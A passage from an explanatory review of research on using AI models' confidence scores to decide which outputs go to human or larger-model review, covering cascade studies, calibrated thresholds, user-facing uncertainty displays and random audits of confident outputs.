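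The reviewer can be another model instead of a person. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested whether a small, cheap model's stated confidence could be used to decide which cases to pass to a larger one. The data were 1,200 conversations in which high-school students explained their reasoning to a chatbot on the learning site Khan Academy. The small model judged whether a student had met a marking criterion, then stated the probability that its judgement was right. If that probability was below a threshold, the larger model's judgement replaced the small model's.

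Three experts had marked all 2,100 decisions, and their majority vote counted as correct. Burleigh measured agreement with it by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Small and large model | AUROC of confidence | Distinct confidence values | Passed on | Kappa, small alone | Kappa, combined | Kappa, large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
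| GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The Claude pair cost 76% less than using its large model for everything, the GPT pair 49% less and the Gemini pair 81% less. The GPT pair saved the least because GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident, so nearly half of its decisions went to the larger model.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal decides whether such a system works, and presents the Gemini pair as the failure. The table only partly supports this. Passing on 13% of decisions closed about 61% of the gap between the two Gemini models, while the Claude pair closed about 53% of a smaller gap, so even three distinct confidence values were useful. But the Gemini pair lacked room to adjust, since even the highest threshold tested, 0.99, passed on only 13% of decisions.

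The Claude result also depends on a reviewer, Opus, that was barely more accurate than the model it reviewed, Haiku. Opus was right 92.9% of the time and Haiku 91.7%, so using Opus for all 2,100 decisions would have reduced the number of errors by only about 25.

The small models did have lower confidence on decisions that people found harder. All three were less confident when the experts disagreed. Haiku's average confidence fell from 91% on unanimous decisions to 83% on those with disagreement, while Gemini's fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. Confidence was also lower when the experts took longer to decide, with a correlation of −0.43 for Haiku, −0.27 for GPT-5.4 nano and −0.18 for Gemini. Burleigh notes that the cause may be simple, such as long conversations that both slow people down and lower the model's confidence.

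A model can recognise that a decision is difficult without recognising that its own answer is wrong. Among the 213 decisions on which the experts disagreed, Haiku's AUROC was only 0.620 and Gemini's was close to chance, partly because the "correct" judgement was itself doubtful.

### One threshold does not suit every model

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently models use the same confidence scale in qualitative coding, where researchers label text by theme. Five models and three trained people labeled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service, choosing from 72 labels. The models stated a confidence with each label they assigned.

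Claude Opus 4.8's agreement with the human labels rose steadily from 17% in the lowest confidence group to 83% at a confidence of 0.9 or above. Overall, its high-confidence labels had an agreement rate 54 percentage points higher than its low-confidence ones. GPT-4o's agreement also rose with confidence, from 27% to 64%, but it never stated a confidence above 0.9. Gemini 3.5 Flash rarely stated a confidence below 0.7, and its agreement barely changed between 0.5 and 0.9.

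Reviewing every label with confidence below 0.9 would therefore work reasonably well for Claude Opus, but it would send all of GPT-4o's labels to a person. For Gemini, a threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 would barely separate good labels from bad ones. Liu and colleagues advise testing each model on the actual task before choosing a threshold.

Agreement with people was also a questionable standard. An independent expert compared pairs of label sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the person's in 51.5% of the cases with a clear preference, which is not distinguishable from an even split. The expert consistently favoured the models' use of 12 of the labels, so sending uncertain cases of those labels to the human coders could have made the results worse.

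### Confidence from written checks

Companies increasingly use one model to judge another's output, and they need to know when to trust the judge. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) describes a method from the job site Indeed. The judge splits a text into claims, compares each with a source such as a résumé, and gives a verdict. The method then calculates a confidence from what the judge wrote, without asking the judge for one. It checks how many steps agree with the verdict, how evenly the claims split, and whether the judge's quotations appear in the source. It combines these measures with simple features such as length, using weights learned from examples with known answers.

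On three of the company's tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy before review | Verdicts flagged | Errors caught | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about applicants | 83.0% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 95.3% |
| Details of jobs | 83.7% | 22.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |
| Relevance of skills | 88.3% | 22.2% | 79.3% | 96.8% |

Flagging the same number of verdicts at random would have caught only 18% to 23% of the errors, so the signal was useful. The figures may be slightly optimistic, because finding the best threshold requires knowing which verdicts were wrong. The 95.3% accuracy in the first row is also inconsistent with that row's other figures, which imply about 94% by Gulati and Wunder's formula.

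These results are not evidence for stated confidence, which VERDI does not use. Qi and colleagues compared the two on four tasks with an older judge, GPT-4.1-mini. VERDI had a much higher AUROC for claims about applicants (0.825 against 0.632) and for the relevance of skills (0.877 against 0.610). Stated confidence did slightly better on judging whether a text contained any such claims, and much better on spotting exaggerated promises, where the judge had little evidence to check.

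VERDI can't detect an argument that is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the judge's errors on a public fact-checking test, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the verdict. If the judge misreads the source at the start, every later step may follow correctly from the mistake.

### How many errors remain in medical records

Cancer researchers often need to know whether a treatment was a patient's first, second or later line of therapy. A change of drugs may start a new line or continue the old one, and the records seldom show which. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini make these decisions for 136 patients with multiple myeloma. Clinicians had already decided every case for another study, so the researchers could simulate a review of the model's decisions and count the errors that remained.

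They measured how many patients someone would have to review before no more than 5% of all the patients were both unreviewed and wrong in at least one decision:

| Order of review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Evidence-calibrated | 44.6% |
| Wrong cases first | 29.8% |

Stated confidence achieved about 38% of the possible saving over random review, and the evidence-calibrated method about 72%. The model rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions, and the researchers multiplied each patient's ratings to get one confidence score. The ranking of patients therefore depended mostly on how many treatments each had received, which is a reasonable guide to the chance of at least one error but doesn't require a language model.

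The evidence-calibrated method ignores the stated confidence and groups similar changes of treatment. If clinicians have reviewed n of the model's decisions of one kind and overturned e of them, it estimates the probability of error as

(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

where π is a starting estimate, based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. With π = 0.2 and no reviews, the estimate is 0.2. After 16 reviews without a correction, it falls to 0.8/20, or 0.04.

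The method also gave a better indication of when to stop reviewing. In a real project, the team can't observe the remaining errors and has to estimate them. The evidence-calibrated estimate fell to 5% when reviewers had seen 56% of the patients, at which point the true figure was 2.1%. The estimate from stated confidence did not fall below 5% until they had seen 84%. One reason is probably that the confidences for a patient's individual decisions are multiplied together, so six decisions at 90% each give an overall confidence of only 53%.

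After each round, the researchers added the clinicians' corrections to the model's prompt. They did this for every order of review, so the comparison between the orders is fair. But it comes from repeated samples of the same 136 patients and may not hold for other hospitals or diseases.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested triage on questions about financial documents. With a fifth of the answers reviewed, a probe of the model's internal values caught 7.5 percentage points more of the errors than P(True) for one model and 12.0 points more for another. For a third model, whose outputs were already a good guide to its mistakes, the probe only matched a combination of output-based signals. Developers with access to a model's internal values can often catch more errors than they would by using confidence taken from its output.

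### When the reviewer makes mistakes

The threshold rule assumes that a review improves an output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) show that this may be true only of uncertain outputs. An AI system and paid raters both checked 1,918 sentences from answers by the chatbot Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%, so having people review everything would have lowered accuracy.

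The AI's confidence was the share of up to 50 repeated ratings that agreed, a measure of self-consistency rather than a stated number. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. With thresholds above about 74%, the combination was no longer better than the AI alone, because people overruled too many correct ratings.

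A reviewer who spots an error may be unable to fix it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest ranking outputs by review value, which is the probability of an error, multiplied by how easily someone can correct it and how serious it is, and divided by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them with deliberately inserted errors. With 144 reviews, almost all the selected answers were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But ranking by review value selected about 102 errors that could be corrected with the available evidence, compared with about 43 for risk alone.

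This advantage depends on what happens to an error that nobody can correct. Park and colleagues gave no credit for finding such an error, although a reviewer could still withhold the answer. Their ranking favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to replace, and left every overstated conclusion of one type unreviewed. When they weighted the remaining errors by seriousness, the ranking did worse than ranking by risk alone.

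### What people do with a displayed confidence

Many systems show the answer and its confidence to the user, who decides whether to check it, rather than putting cases in a queue for review. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that when participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation, their confidence in the answer was much less well calibrated than the model's own. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

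Trials of showing people the model's confidence have been discouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, randomly assigned 192 people to four versions of an AI assistant. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with its help, and the assistant was wrong on four of them. One version showed no uncertainty. The others showed it as a single stated figure for the whole answer, a figure for each reasoning step, or colours marking the less probable words.

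| Display | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Single figure | 61.7% | 65.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Figure for each step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| Coloured words | 64.8% | 73.0% | no clear change | no clear change |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant. Showing figures for each step made people check outside sources less often. Villavicencio and colleagues think these figures may have seemed informative enough to replace a search. Colouring words made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

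The single figure may have directed people's attention toward wrong answers. Participants who saw it reported searching the web for about half of the wrong answers and about 40% of the right ones. But people who saw no uncertainty also searched somewhat more when the AI was wrong, so the figure may have added little. The displayed uncertainty came from GPT-4o-mini and was not selected for quality, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit from better confidence estimates.

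An experiment with 400 participants tested a permanent warning, highlighting of uncertain words, and answers that only implied the solution. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), all three reduced overreliance on the AI in at least some versions. But they generally did not help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

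An AI's high confidence can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, and it doesn't measure how carefully they checked.

Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong. Those who also saw its reasoning were 84% accurate when the AI was right, but lost the benefit when it was wrong. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong.

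When these assisted raters handled the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this gain, because some raters had done the task before. In a later round, more experienced raters reached 90.3% without help. Quotations no longer improved their work, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made it worse.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people who checked answers about documents relied more on the AI when they saw a model's explanation, and missed errors when the explanation supported a wrong answer. Seeing passages from the document lowered their reliance, sometimes too much. Based on these findings, the safest design uses the model's confidence to choose which outputs a person reviews, then shows that person the evidence without the model's verdict or confidence.

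### Why a threshold stops working

A threshold that works today can fail without anyone noticing. The most obvious cause is a change of model, since Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini have different confidence scales. Meyer and colleagues warn that a provider's update may change both a commercial model's accuracy and its calibration. Even rewording the request for confidence can move some answers across the threshold.

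New inputs can do the same with an unchanged model. In Burleigh's study, Claude Haiku's ECE was 0.051 on decisions where the experts agreed and 0.209 where they disagreed, so a batch with more ambiguous answers would need a different threshold. Trained signals have this problem too. VERDI's weights had an AUROC of 0.855 on the company's own data but 0.517 on news summaries, which is almost chance. Gulati and Wunder moved their probes between two sets of maths problems, and the AUROC fell for every model in both directions. They also changed the models' numerical precision and the permitted answer length, so the new problems may not be the only cause. They recommend testing a score again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs.

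When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, many outputs tie, and a threshold can't separate them. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. Suppose 870 of 1,000 outputs have a confidence of 100% and people have time to review 200. They can start with the 130 less confident outputs, but stated confidence can't help them choose the other 70 from the 870 that are tied. A second signal, such as agreement between two answers, can break the ties.

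The most serious problem is that reviewers don't see confident errors. If a team reviews only outputs with confidence below 95%, its records will show many mistakes caught, which looks like success, but will contain nothing about the outputs above the threshold. If a new version of the model starts making errors at 99% confidence, the number of errors found may even fall.

Meyer and colleagues had a model write 100 biographical claims and give its confidence in each. Wikipedia contradicted five of them. The model's confidence averaged 83% on those five and 92% on the supported claims, so ranking claims by confidence was useful. However, the model gave one of the five a confidence of at least 90%. The contradicted claims were also difficult to find. When the researchers checked the 20 claims that a second model had marked as contradicted, 15 of the labels were wrong.

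### Auditing a random sample

The remedy is to also review a random sample of the confident outputs. In the earlier example, a good ranking left 800 unreviewed outputs with 20 errors. A random audit of 100 would find two or three errors on average. The audit would take 200 minutes, and catching those errors would save about 100, so the information would take a net 100 minutes or so to get.

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If it finds 3 errors in 100 outputs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 8%. An audit can also find no errors when some exist. If there were 20 errors among the 800 outputs, an audit of 100 would miss all of them about 7% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of n outputs contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n, so it takes about 300 outputs without an error to support a claim that the rate is below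 1%.

Audits are much better at detecting large changes. If an update raised the error rate among confident outputs from 2.5% to 10%, a sample of 100 would contain about ten errors, and the chance of finding three or fewer would be under 1%. A team can therefore audit a few outputs every day to watch for such changes and take a larger sample after a new model version, a new prompt or a new kind of input.

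The sample has to be random within the group of outputs that nobody otherwise reviews. Checking outputs that users complain about is useful, but it misses errors that users don't notice. Oni and colleagues' reviewers saw some confident decisions because they checked every change of treatment for each selected patient. But those patients had the least certain records, so confident decisions about other patients might have had a different error rate.

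The audit results also help correct the threshold, because they show how often outputs at 95% or 99% confidence are right, which the ordinary reviews cannot show. Wu and colleagues found that even a fairly small set of checked answers gave most of the benefit of recalibration. The auditors should not see the model's confidence, which is high for every output in this sample. Jain and colleagues' raters made more mistakes when they saw the model's confidence beside a wrong verdict.
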